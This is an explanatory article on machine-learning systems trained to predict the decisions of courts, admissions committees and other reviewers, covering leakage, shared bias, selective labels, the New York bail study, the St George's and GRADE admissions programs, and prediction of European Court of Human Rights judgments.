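# AI systems trained to predict the decisions of regulators and reviewers

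## Predicting approval and measuring merit

Courts, patent offices, drug regulators, research funders, scientific conferences and visa services all decide whether to approve what people submit, and most keep records of their decisions. A decision predictor is a machine-learning model that learns from past decisions to forecast new ones. It usually outputs an estimated chance of approval.

A decision predictor estimates whether a panel will approve an application, such as one for a research grant. People often read its output as an estimate of whether the panel should approve it, because a score of 0.8 beside a proposal looks like a mark for quality. Whether the panel should approve it depends on merit, meaning the quality that a review exists to judge, such as the scientific value of a proposal, the safety of a drug or the novelty of an invention. How closely the score follows merit depends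 on how closely the panel's decisions do, which the model's accuracy does not measure.

### Training, testing and leakage

The models are trained on past applications, each paired with a target to predict. The target can be a decision label, which records what a reviewer decided, or an outcome label, which records what happened later, such as citations to the finished work, a court ruling on the patent, or the withdrawal of a drug on safety grounds. Decision labels are plentiful and available as soon as the decision is made, and sometimes they are the only labels that exist. *When Should Humans Step In?* (2026) uses 3,408 papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR, and its target is the average of each paper's reviewer scores because peer review provides no true score.

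Outcome labels also have gaps. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) studied child abuse hotlines, where call workers decide which reports deserve a home visit. The models used there predict whether the authorities will later remove the child from the home. But a child can be in danger and get help without being removed, so a model can predict removal well and still miss children whom the call workers rightly worry about.

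Training adjusts the model's parameters to bring its outputs as close as possible to the labels. Developers then test the model on cases they held back. The simplest measure is accuracy, the share of those decisions it predicts correctly, which depends heavily on the mix of cases. If a panel rejects nine in ten applications, a program that always answers "no" scores 90%. Many developers therefore use a balanced test set, with equal numbers of approvals and rejections, on which guessing scores 50%.

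Balancing the test set makes accuracy easier to interpret but also easier to misapply. A model that correctly classifies 70% of approvals and 70% of rejections scores 70% on a balanced test set. But when one in ten applications succeeds, as in a real pool, only about 21% of the model's predicted approvals will be correct, because the rejected applications it misclassifies far outnumber the successful ones it identifies. Another common measure is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

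High accuracy can also come from leakage, which occurs when a model's input includes information that would not exist before the decision and that reveals the outcome. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) describes two labels that its own checks caught. The first counted a proposed addition to mathlib, a library of computer-checked mathematics, as having passed review smoothly if reviewers had opened no discussion threads, which anyone could determine from the review metadata. The second counted a public comment on a draft regulation as successful if any matching agency response reported a change. Comments with more matching responses had more chances to count as successes, and the number of responses alone scored 0.695 as a predictor. That score fell to 0.589 when the label was instead set by a majority vote among the responses. An applicant asking about a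 pending case has no discussion threads or agency responses to provide, so a model loses any accuracy that depends on them.

Even with all leakage removed, accuracy measures how closely the model's outputs match reviewers' verdicts, not the merit of the applications. If a panel approved applications by the first letter of the applicant's surname, a model could predict the panel's verdicts almost perfectly.

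### Merit, shared bias, habit and noise

It helps to write a reviewer's score as a sum:

score = merit + shared bias + individual habit + noise

Shared bias is a tendency unrelated to merit that most reviewers in a system share, such as favoring famous universities. An individual habit is a tendency particular to one reviewer, such as unusual leniency. Noise is variation that neither merit nor any stable tendency explains, as when the same reviewer would have given the same file a different mark on another morning.

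When a model sees only the application, the usual training methods pull its output toward the average score that similar applications received. Over a thousand similar proposals, lenient reviewers offset harsh ones and good days offset bad ones, so individual habits and noise average out. A preference that nearly every reviewer holds does not average out, and it cannot be distinguished from merit in the model's output.

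In an invented example, the four parts of a score vary independently, with variances of 1 for merit, 0.25 for shared bias, 0.5 for individual habit and 1.25 for noise. A single reviewer's scores then have a variance of 3, and their correlation with merit is 1/√3, or 0.58. If a model recovers merit and shared bias perfectly, its scores have a variance of 1.25, and their correlation with merit rises to 1/√1.25, or 0.89. But shared bias makes up 20% of the variance in the model's scores, compared with 8% for a single reviewer.

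That case is optimistic because it assumes the model has all the relevant information. Reviewers may know things that are not in the file, from an interview or long experience in the field. If only half the variance in merit is visible in the file, the model's scores have a variance of 0.75, their correlation with merit falls back to 0.58, and shared bias accounts for a third of their variance.

| Source of the score | Correlation with merit | Shared bias as part of the score's variance | Agreement with one new reviewer's verdicts, balanced test set |
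|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.58 | 8% | 64% |
| Model, all merit visible | 0.89 | 20% | 72% |
| Model, half of merit visible | 0.58 | 33% | 67% |
| Perfect measure of merit | 1.00 | 0% | 70% |

The last column assumes bell-shaped distributions and reviewers who approve the better-scoring half. A perfect measure of merit predicts a reviewer's decisions with 70% accuracy, while a model that mixes merit with the reviewers' shared bias reaches 72%, so a developer who chooses between them on accuracy would choose the biased model. The model that captures half of merit predicts a reviewer's decisions better than a fellow reviewer would, at 67% against 64%, but it tracks merit no better than the fellow reviewer does and has four times the share of bias.

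The arithmetic also assumes that reviewers are assigned cases regardless of content, that there are enough training data to average out the noise, and that the text shows everything that triggers the shared bias. A bias triggered by something outside the text, such as an accent at interview, would average out along with the noise. The assumption that bias is independent of merit is probably the weakest. If reviewers favour well-known universities and proposals from those universities really are somewhat better, the preference is partly a bias and partly a rough guide to merit, and the two can't be cleanly separated.

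A funder can measure some of these parts from its own files. If two reviewers score each proposal, what their scores have in common gives the sum of merit and shared bias, and each reviewer's record over many proposals gives that reviewer's habits. But the funder cannot separate merit from shared bias using scores alone. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that, without further assumptions, an analyst cannot tell from any record of expert decisions whether a belief the experts share is correct.

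One way to get outside evidence is to change a feature that should not matter and see whether the score changes. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) did this in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, using 1,112 applications to a master's program in public policy that admissions officers had marked from 4 to 20. They treated the officers' marks as the truth, then added a known bias, raising men's marks and lowering women's by up to 2.5 points on average. The inputs to their models included embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that summarise the essays, letters and résumés. Gender was not an input, but a second model could recover it from the embeddings with an AUC of 0.996.

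The researchers then switched the names, pronouns and other gender cues in each file. They calculated that about 91% of any gap they had added to the marks should reappear between the male and female versions of the same application, and the measured gaps broadly matched this. With no bias added, the model still favoured the female versions by 0.64 points, with a wide margin of error, so a decision predictor may show a bias that its reviewers never had. Isley and colleagues suggest that the embeddings missed something relevant to admission that correlates with gender, and that the model used gender as a proxy for it.

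The researchers in that experiment had planted the bias themselves, but Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for an unknown one in judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. A model that saw only the defendant's mug shot accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the variation that any of their models could predict. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters of its ranking, compared with 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes. Race, skin color, age and the facial traits known from earlier psychology research explained little of the model's predictive power. Volunteers who compared synthetic faces that the model scored high and low named two features, grooming and a heavy face. Judges did release well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants more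 often.

A defendant's facial appearance is a surface feature, a property that can predict a decision without bearing on merit. Ludwig and Mullainathan tentatively conclude that judges are making an error when it influences them, since it did not seem to track defendants' actual risk. In a written application, length, layout and wording can also be surface features.

### When a model learns one reviewer's habits

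A model averages out reviewers' individual habits only if it cannot tell the reviewers apart. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a model can. They gathered 147,297 ratings of short texts by 2,614 people, for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness, and trained a language model to predict how a particular person would rate a particular text. Adding the rater's identification number to the input improved the predictions far more than adding the rater's age, gender, race and education. The demographic details helped mainly with raters whose combination of details was unique and therefore identified them. Neither kind of information helped with raters who were not in the training data.

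A model can also infer the reviewer's identity. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019) examined language datasets whose examples were written by crowd workers, and found that a model could often identify the worker from the text alone. An examiner's notes, if left in an application file, could reveal the examiner's identity in the same way.

Assignment by subject has a similar effect. If a patent office sends every battery application to one strict examiner, the model learns that battery applications tend to fail. The cause is the examiner's strictness, so the prediction will be wrong once a more lenient examiner takes over. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that hotline staff who work nights and weekends may hear very different calls than other staff do. To address this, they estimate how much each worker's past decisions influence a given prediction. If one or two workers account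 for most of the influence, the researchers do not treat the prediction as a consensus.

### Selective labels and the New York bail study

Later outcomes could serve as training labels that do not depend on a reviewer's taste, but reviewers' decisions determine which outcomes can be observed. A rejected drug never reaches the patients who would have shown whether it was safe. *The Selective Labels Problem* names this gap and illustrates it with bail decisions, where researchers can observe whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases the defendant.

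The cases with unknown outcomes also differ from those with known outcomes. Suppose judges can see gang tattoos, which the data do not record, and never release a young defendant who has one. The young defendants with known outcomes then all lack tattoos, and a model trained on those outcomes will underestimate the risk of releasing young defendants in general. Statisticians can sometimes correct for lopsided samples by giving more weight to rare cases. That fails where reviewers always refuse a certain kind of application, because the sample then contains no outcomes for applications of that kind.

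Inconsistent reviewers make this easier. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020), a study of résumé screening, argues that erratic decisions work as accidental experiments because they let through some candidates whom the screeners would normally reject. According to Cowgill, an algorithm can remove the bias in past decisions only if those decisions were noisy enough, and will otherwise preserve the bias or make it worse. The danger grows once a model does the approving, because its predictions then shape the data that later models learn from. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that in this kind of feedback loop, retraining only on accepted cases can lead arbitrarily far from the desired model.

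*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), a study of bail decisions, is the most thorough attempt to work around selective labels. The 2017 working paper version starts from 758,027 defendants who were arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013 and whose cases called for a decision on pretrial release. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released later failed to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only the risk of failure to appear, so the outcome label here is unusually close to a measure of merit.

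The researchers trained one model on the outcomes of defendants whom judges had released. It used age, current charge and past record to predict whether a defendant would fail to appear in court, with an AUC of 0.707. Judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1%, and 56.3% of those released missed court. The judges may have misread the risk, or they may have recognized it and still thought jail too harsh.

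Kleinberg and colleagues used differences in judges' leniency to tell these apart. Which judge hears a case in New York depends largely on who is on duty, so judges sitting in the same courthouse, month and weekday see similar defendants on average. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, and the next fifth released 6.6 percentage points fewer. The researchers took the people released by the most lenient judges and simulated jailing more of them, in order of predicted risk, until the release rate matched that of the stricter group. The simulation only removes people from the released group, whose outcomes are all known, so its result can be compared with what the stricter judges achieved with similar defendants.

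They trained a second model on the same kind of inputs to predict whether judges would release a defendant. This decision predictor was not trained on who came back to court. Ranking defendants by its predicted chance of jail gives a third line for the comparison.

| Who chooses the additional defendants to jail | Fall in failures to appear if jailing rises by 6.6 points | Rise in jailing needed for a 9.9% fall |
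|---|---|---|
| Second most lenient fifth of judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model of judges' decisions | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Model of later outcomes | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The stricter judges could have drawn all their additional detainees from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third came from that group, which suggests misjudged risk more than reluctance to jail.

The decision predictor beat the judges it had learned from, an effect that the psychologist Robyn Dawes described in 1971. The judges had more information than the model, including the defendant's demeanour in court. But their departures from their usual pattern seem to have made their decisions worse on average, and the model reproduced only the pattern. Models trained on a single judge's cases also outperformed the actual decisions, so pooling many judges into one model explains at most part of the effect. In the four-part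 split, most of this gain comes from removing noise.

The improvement from the second model to the third is larger when measured by failures to appear, and training on decision labels could not have produced it. Part of it presumably reflects mistakes common to judges. It could also reflect aims that judges share but the outcome label omits, such as preventing new crimes. Kleinberg and colleagues checked for this by simulating a re-ranking of all defendants by their risk of failing to appear. Re-arrests fell by 11.1% and re-arrests for violent crime by 15%, with no change in the number jailed.

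The comparison would mislead if the most lenient judges were unusually good at spotting danger signs missing from the data. To test that, the researchers trained a model only on people those judges released and used it to predict outcomes among people stricter judges released. The predictions fitted well, which suggests that the lenient judges did not have this skill.

The study's best-known figures have weaker support. The 2018 article reports that releasing defendants strictly by predicted risk could cut crime, which in the New York data means failures to appear, by up to 24.7% with no change in jailing, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. That policy would free people whom judges had jailed, so the researchers had to estimate their outcomes from those of similar defendants who had been released. Under the harshest assumption they tried, that everyone jailed by the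 most lenient judges would have failed to appear, 58.3% of the first gain and 44.2% of the second remained. Both figures also depend on judges following the model every time. *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, a Courthouse News article, reports a later, more cautious estimate by Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of New York City's judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

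Other researchers have since used differences in reviewers' leniency to train models as well as to test them. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) applies this approach to 10,459 home-loan records, randomly assigned to ten simulated loan officers with different approval standards. Any such method needs several reviewers who differ in leniency, cases assigned to them more or less at random, and outcomes that arrive soon enough to be useful. A drug agency that makes one collective decision on each drug doesn't allow this comparison between reviewers.

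## Two admissions programs built from past committee decisions

Two universities screened real applicants for years with programs built to imitate their admissions committees' decisions. St George's Hospital Medical School in London used one in the 1980s, and the computer science department of the University of Texas at Austin used one from 2013 until early 2020. Both programs were simple enough for outsiders to learn what they rewarded and penalized.

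### St George's Hospital Medical School

In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, began writing a program to do the first stage of selection. He wanted to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors. IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI* reports that assessors rejected three-quarters of about 2,500 applicants a year on the written form alone, while about 70% of those interviewed received an offer.

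Franglen observed the selectors' decisions over several years and adjusted the program by hand until it reproduced them, so the program did not learn from data in the modern sense. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that investigated the school, wrote in its 1988 report that "the program aimed to mimic the judgements of the selectors" (quoted in Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2025, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). *A Blot on the Profession*, a *British Medical Journal* editorial by Lowry and Macpherson (1988), reports that by 1979 the program's scores had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial selection.

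The national application form did not ask about race, so the program classed applicants as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian" from their surname and place of birth. Franglen had included weights against non-Caucasians and women because they made the program match the selectors' past decisions more closely. IEEE Spectrum reports that the Commission found a non-European name could take 15 points off an applicant's score and being a woman took off three on average.

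Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, saw the effect on a single application. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020), Collier describes passing an office in November 1986 where an administrator, William Evans, was entering applications. Collier asked Evans to enter one applicant as a white man. The score was 19, low enough for an interview. Entered as a non-white woman, the same applicant scored 37, high enough that she would have been rejected. The 18-point difference equals the two penalties added together. Isley and colleagues ran essentially the same test on their admissions models decades later.

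Collier and a colleague, Aggrey Burke, went to the Commission, which concluded that the school had broken the law. Lowry and Macpherson report that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or origin.

The school had missed earlier chances to stop. Evans had raised the problem in 1984, and his manager told him to keep it confidential. Staff reviewing the program noticed the rules about names and birthplaces, but Franglen assured them that the rules came from past admissions data and would have only a marginal effect. Administrators had also taken the high correlation as proof that the program could replace the selectors.

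Lowry and Macpherson instead concluded from the correlation that the program added no new bias and merely reflected what was already there. That is broadly right, but a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance in the panel's gradings unexplained, so the program could still have penalized a small group more or less harshly than the selectors did.

The school looked fair from the outside because about 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and its record was better than that of most London medical schools. Clearing, the late round in which British universities fill leftover places after exam results come out, explains much of this. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) reports that 37% of the school's non-Caucasian entrants came through clearing, compared with 11% of Caucasians. These students had earned the grades and bypassed the initial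 screening.

Lowry and Macpherson worried that the comparison with other schools may also have made St George's look better than it should have, since selectors elsewhere could have been discriminating more, without a program. They added that a school's share of minority students means little without knowing their share among applicants, which nobody then recorded. The Commission recommended adding a question on racial origin to the national form. It also said that staff who use a program to select applicants are responsible for finding out what it contains. St George's scrapped the program and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

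### GRADE at the University of Texas

GRADE (Graduate Admissions Evaluator) learned its weights from past committee decisions. Austin Waters, then a graduate student, and Risto Miikkulainen, a professor, built it for a computer science department whose PhD applications had nearly tripled since the early 1990s. The department still gave every application at least two full reviews. *GRADE* (Waters and Miikkulainen, 2013) describes the system in enough detail to follow each step.

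The developers trained the system on 1,467 applications from 2009 to 2012, each labeled admitted or rejected. The inputs included grades, scores on the GRE (a standard exam for graduate applicants), research area, preferred adviser and the wording of recommendation letters. The system also used the historical odds of admission for applicants from each person's last university, and that university's reputation ("elite", "good" or "other"), based on a survey of the department's faculty. The developers left out publications and awards because they had no reliable way to extract them, and personal statements because these did not improve the predictions.

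GRADE used logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results to get a total *z*, and converts that into a probability of admission:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training included a penalty on the total size of the weights, which set the weights of unhelpful features to zero and left only 58 of the 427 features in use. High undergraduate grades, a strong quantitative GRE score and a university with a good admission record raised an applicant's chances. Words like "best" and "research" in letters also raised them, while "good", "class" and "programming" lowered them.

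Applicants who wanted to study machine learning or robotics also scored lower, because the department had many well-qualified applicants in those areas. The lower scores make sense as predictions of admission but not as measures of merit, since two equally able applicants would get different scores if only one chose a crowded field.

The system converted each probability into a score out of five, the scale reviewers used, and the department sorted its 588 applicants in 2013 by this score.

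| GRADE score | Applicants | What the reviewer had to do |
|---|---|---|
| Above 4.4 | 27 | Check the score |
| Between 3.83 and 4.4 | 148 | Review the file in full |
| 3.83 or below | 413 | Check the score |

A check took about a fifth as long as a full review. The reviewer looked for things the model lacked, such as publications, and did a full review if the score seemed wrong. Files near the cutoff then went to a second round. (The "la Caixa" Foundation later screened grant proposals by similar means.)

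Full reviews fell about 70%, from 2.06 per applicant in 2011 to 0.62 in 2013. The drop is 58% if you include 150 reviews by committee members who ignored the instructions. Waters and Miikkulainen estimate that reviewing took 145 hours in total, compared with 549 under the old process. Those figures depend partly on reviewers' estimates of how long they spent on a file.

GRADE predicted 87.1% of the 2013 decisions correctly. The committee admitted only 92 people, so predicting rejection for everyone would have been correct 84.4% of the time. The model was more useful at the bottom of the pool, where it could identify about half of the rejected applicants with almost no mistakes. Reviewers could see GRADE's scores in 2013, so the scores may have influenced the decisions they were supposed to predict. Reviewers did not see the scores in a trial the year before, but the published accuracy is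 for 2013 only.

To check for bias, the developers added gender, ethnicity and national origin as features. All three received zero weight, and Waters and Miikkulainen concluded that the department's decisions were based on academic merit.

If the committee had marked down women or minorities as bluntly as St George's did, the check would probably have shown a weight on gender or ethnicity. But the training penalty removes small effects, and it can remove a feature when others carry the same information. For example, other features can carry information about ethnicity (the applicant's university) or gender (a recommendation letter). A zero weight on ethnicity also doesn't show whether "elite" universities deserved the advantage they got.

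GRADE attracted little notice until the end of 2020, when its developers spoke to physicists at the University of Maryland. The day before the talk, Yasmeen Musthafa, a doctoral student in plasma physics, criticized the system on Twitter. During the talk, the Texas department tweeted that it had stopped using GRADE, citing "the potential to encode bias into ML-based systems". A university spokesperson later gave a different reason, saying the system had become too difficult to maintain. The Register's *Uni revealed it killed off its PhD-applicant screening AI* (2020) reports both explanations.

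Critics told Inside Higher Ed (2020) that the model could undervalue women's colleges and historically Black universities, and that recommenders tend to describe women and men in different words. Manish Raghavan, who studied algorithmic bias at Cornell, was surprised that nobody seemed to have compared scores across demographic groups. Steve Rolston, who chaired Maryland's physics department, doubted that human review offered much protection, because a reviewer who has seen a low score will read the file differently.

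Miikkulainen replied in The Register that, as far as the developers could measure, GRADE had not added bias, and that few techniques for measuring it existed in 2013. The university stressed that at least one faculty member had evaluated every applicant. But the critics mostly objected that GRADE preserved the committee's bias, which could be true even if it added none. Without scores broken down by group, it is hard to say how much harm GRADE did, if any.

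### Models that outperform the people they copy

There is also a serious case for such programs, and it predates both of them. Psychologists use the term judgmental bootstrapping for the method of fitting a formula to an expert's past judgments and then using the formula in place of the expert.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, compared 29 clinical psychologists with models of their own judgments. Each psychologist had looked at 861 psychiatric patients' results on a personality questionnaire and rated how psychotic, as opposed to neurotic, each patient seemed. Goldberg fitted a weighted sum of the 11 questionnaire scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses. The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model. The models generally did better than the psychologists on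 new cases too.

A formula shows where the advantage comes from:

model's advantage = G·Rₑ·(1 − Rₛ) − C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

Here Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the questionnaire scores can predict the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well one can predict the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between those two weighted sums, and C is the correlation between their prediction errors. The part before the minus sign is the gain from applying the psychologist's policy the same way every time. The part after it is the loss of any insight that a weighted sum can't express, such as an informative combination of scores. For the typical psychologist, the gain slightly exceeded the loss, at about 0.072 compared with 0.046.

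Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists did better still, with a correlation of 0.35, compared with 0.33 for a model of that average. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency that a model would correct. A committee that pools several careful reviews therefore has less to gain from a model of its judgments than a single reviewer does.

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) summarizes data on 111 graduate students in psychology who entered the University of Oregon between 1964 and 1967. In 1969 faculty members rated how well the students had turned out. Robyn Dawes compared those ratings with several predictors, including formulas based on GRE scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college.

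| Predictor | Correlation with later faculty ratings |
|---|---|
| Admissions committee's average rating | 0.19 |
| Model of the committee's ratings | 0.25 |
| Formula fitted to the later faculty ratings | 0.38 |
| The three measures, weighted equally | 0.48 |

The committee's figure is less reliable than its fame suggests. It comes from only 23 students, because the committee kept changing its rating scale, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.24 to 0.56. All the students had been admitted, and selection narrows the range of the committee's ratings more than the range of grades or test scores, which puts the committee at a disadvantage. The outcome was the opinion of faculty in the same department, who may share some of the committee's tastes.

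Other studies besides Oregon's support the general finding. Dawes counts 26 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists as less accurate than models of their own judgments, and cites a University of Illinois study in which the model of each judge predicted students' grades better than the judge did. The one published exception Dawes knew of involved 43 loan officers predicting bankruptcies. The officers classified 74% of firms correctly and their models 72%, but when Goldberg rescaled the financial ratios and refitted the models, most were more accurate than the officers they were based on.

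In a later review, *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models* (1981), Colin Camerer also concluded that a model will improve slightly on the judge it imitates under almost any realistic conditions. *Determinants of Linear Judgment* (2008), by Natalia Karelaia and Robin Hogarth, pooled results from 249 judgment tasks and found that replacing judges with models of them helped on average, though how much depended on the task.

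### How one program can select better and still discriminate

A model removes noise but keeps shared bias, so it can be more accurate than the people it copies and still discriminate. Removing noise can even leave the people disadvantaged by that bias worse off.

Suppose a school interviews the top quarter of its applicants, as scored by selectors. Merit has a standard deviation of 1, and the selectors' scores add random error with the same standard deviation. A small minority group has the same average merit as the other applicants, but the selectors subtract half a point from each minority applicant's score. A program then reproduces the selectors' scoring exactly, including the penalty, but without the random error.

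| | Selectors | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Average merit of majority applicants interviewed | 0.90 | 1.27 |
| Majority applicants interviewed | 25% | 25% |
| Minority applicants interviewed | 15% | 12% |
| Chance of an interview for a minority applicant with merit of 1 | 33% | 0% |

The program chooses better applicants, as Goldberg and Dawes would expect, but it also interviews fewer people from the minority. Under the old system, a minority applicant with merit of 1 had a one-in-three chance of an interview, depending on the selector's mood. The program never interviews that applicant, even though a merit of 1 is comfortably above the standard it requires of everyone else.

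The St George's program may also have picked better future doctors than a tired assessor did, though Collier's two scores would be just as damning if it had. Nobody can say whether it did, because the school tested the program against the panel's gradings. Waters and Miikkulainen likewise compared GRADE with the committee's decisions and scores, not with how students fared. Goldberg and Dawes could show an improvement only because they had outcomes to check against.

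Where outcomes exist, they are a better training target than past decisions, as in the New York bail study. Goldberg proposed modelling the judge for situations that lack outcomes, and in the psychiatric data a formula derived from actual diagnoses reached 0.44, compared with 0.31 for the typical model of a judge. Where no outcomes are available, Dawes's equal weights offer most of the consistency without copying anyone's preferences about how much each factor should count, but someone still has to choose which factors to add up. At St George's, a sum of exam grades would have excluded surnames, but the Texas department would still have had to decide whether attending an elite university should count.

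## Predicting judgments of the European Court of Human Rights

The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, hears complaints that a state has breached the European Convention on Human Rights. Each article of the convention protects a right, and for each article at issue the court finds either a violation or no violation. Researchers often use the court's judgments to study decision predictors because they are published online in a standard format. The first well-known result, in 2016, looked impressive, and researchers have spent the ten years since working out how much of it would hold in practice.

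### The 79% result

For *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras, Tsarapatsanis and colleagues collected 584 cases about torture and inhuman treatment, fair trials, and private and family life. The court had found a violation in half of them. The researchers counted how often the 2,000 most frequent words and short phrases appeared in each section of a judgment, and grouped phrases that tended to occur in the same cases into 30 topics. They then trained a support vector machine, a standard method that weights each feature to separate the two outcomes as well as possible. They trained it on nine-tenths of the cases, tested it on the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every case had been used for testing.

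The best version combined the topics with the "Circumstances" subsection, which describes what happened to the applicant. It predicted 79% of the outcomes correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The Circumstances alone gave 76%, and the section containing the legal arguments gave only 62%. Aletras and colleagues saw this as some support for legal realism, the theory that judges respond more to the facts of a case than to legal rules.

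That support is weak, because even a judge who applied the rules to the letter would decide on the facts, since the rules determine which facts matter. The legal section was also missing from many cases. Aletras and colleagues count 360 cases without one and explain that the court had declared such cases inadmissible. They treated inadmissible cases as non-violations, but their data contain only 292 non-violations, so inadmissibility cannot explain all the missing sections.

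The larger problem is leakage, because the court writes the Circumstances and publishes them with its decision. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged that the court might word the facts to suit the outcome it preferred. They thought the risk was limited, since the court mostly relies on facts that national courts have already established and the parties seldom dispute. Pasquale and Cashwell (2018), in *Prediction, Persuasion, and the Jurisprudence of Behaviorism*, were not persuaded and compared the exercise to "predicting" whether a judge had cereal for breakfast from a nutritional analysis of what was on the judge's plate at the time.

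This kind of leakage can occur even if no single sentence reveals the outcome. A judge who has decided against the applicant may write more about what the authorities did right. Someone deciding whether to bring a case has no such text, only their own account and perhaps some rulings from national courts.

Masha Medvedeva and colleagues later tried making predictions from documents that the court produces before judgment. *Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predictions got worse, but notes that early documents may also lack legally relevant information. The drop therefore can't be attributed to leakage alone.

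### Later cases and judges' surnames

In 2020 Medvedeva, Michel Vols and Martijn Wieling published a larger study covering nine articles of the convention. They left out the legal arguments and reached an average accuracy of 75% on balanced data, with training and test cases from the same years. For the three articles with the most cases, they also trained on older cases and tested on newer ones, as any practical use would require. Accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%, and it was lower when the gap between the training and test cases was longer.

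The older cases made a smaller training set, which could have explained the fall. To check, the researchers drew an equally small training set from all years, and the model did almost as well as before. The longest gap, ten years, left far fewer cases, so the lack of data probably did some harm there. Disputes and the law both change over time. For example, the article on private life protects correspondence, which meant something quite different forty years ago.

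In a third experiment, Medvedeva and colleagues gave the model only the surnames of the judges on each panel, and it still averaged 65% accuracy. They concluded that the judges influence the decision to a large extent, which would mean the model was learning individual judges' habits.

A model that predicts judgments from the judges' surnames could be right well over 50% of the time without learning anything about any judge, because the surnames roughly indicate the accused country and the period. Seven judges normally hear a case, and one of them is always the judge elected for the accused country. The others usually come from the same section of the court, and each section tends to handle the same group of countries. Judges also serve limited terms, so their names help date the case. Knowing the country helps predict the outcome because countries differ in the complaints brought against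 them and in how often they lose.

The model also had no record of how each judge voted. In its training data, panels that included the Polish judge Lech Garlicki found no violation of the right to an effective remedy in 38 cases and a violation in 6. For discrimination, the split was 36 to 34. A run of similar complaints against Poland could produce the 38-to-6 split even if Garlicki voted as any colleague would have.

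The New York bail study could separate the effect of judges from the effect of their cases because the duty roster largely determined which judge heard which case. Strasbourg has no such roster, so the nearest equivalent would be to compare panels that heard the same kind of complaint against the same country in the same years. Individual judges may well have some effect, but the surname experiment cannot measure how large it is.

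### Always guessing "violation"

Most complaints that reach a judgment succeed. In slides discussing the study by Medvedeva and colleagues, Chen (2018) noted that about 80% of the rulings in its data found a violation, so always guessing "violation" would be more accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time.

Chen is right to caution anyone who quotes the accuracy figure, but the comparison understates how informative the model is. Suppose a model correctly classifies 75% of violations and 75% of non-violations, and four in five cases are violations. Its predictions of a violation will be right 92% of the time, and its predictions of no violation 43% of the time. Most of the applicants it predicts will lose would therefore win, but 43% is still about twice the 20% that picking cases at random would achieve.

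*Predicting the Outcome of Judicial Decisions made by the European Court* (O'Sullivan and Beel, 2019) compared models with the simple rule of always guessing the most common past outcome for each article, using test cases with a realistic mix of outcomes. Across twelve articles, the models averaged 68.83% accuracy and the rule 86.68%. The paper gives the difference as 29.7%, but it is 17.85 percentage points, or about 26% of the models' score. The rule was more accurate on all but three articles, which had only 52 test cases in total.

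Some of this shortfall comes from the training method. O'Sullivan and Beel trained on equal numbers of violations and non-violations, so their models could not learn that violations are far more common, and most of their errors were missed violations. Adjusting the models to the true odds would probably recover much of the lost accuracy, mainly by making them predict "violation" more often. O'Sullivan and Beel also point out that a rule that gives every case the same answer cannot help decide which cases to hear first, whereas a model might.

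### Cues with no legal meaning

In *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases* (2022), Santosh, Xu and colleagues, whose team included a specialist in the court's law, examined what such models rely on. In a widely used dataset of about 11,000 cases, they found that 2,608 of the 3,549 non-violations in the training portion were inadmissible cases. The court had rejected these on formal or procedural grounds, such as a missed deadline, without ruling on whether anyone's rights had been violated.

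Inadmissibility decisions follow a different template from full judgments. Their facts section almost always opens with a sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer, so the word "represented" appeared in 68% of non-violation cases and only 17% of violation cases. Paragraph numbers in that section also start lower, because a full judgment has another numbered section before it. The model depended heavily on these surface features. When the researchers deleted the paragraph numbers from the test cases, its macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to performance on each outcome, dropped from 81 to 51 out of 100. Adding the word "represented" to the facts of a violation case could reverse the prediction.

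Santosh and colleagues first retrained the model on text without paragraph numbers. They then added adversarial training, in which other networks learn to predict the country, the text's length and the presence of suspect words from the main model's internal representation of a case. The main model learns to predict the outcome while making those other predictions as difficult as possible.

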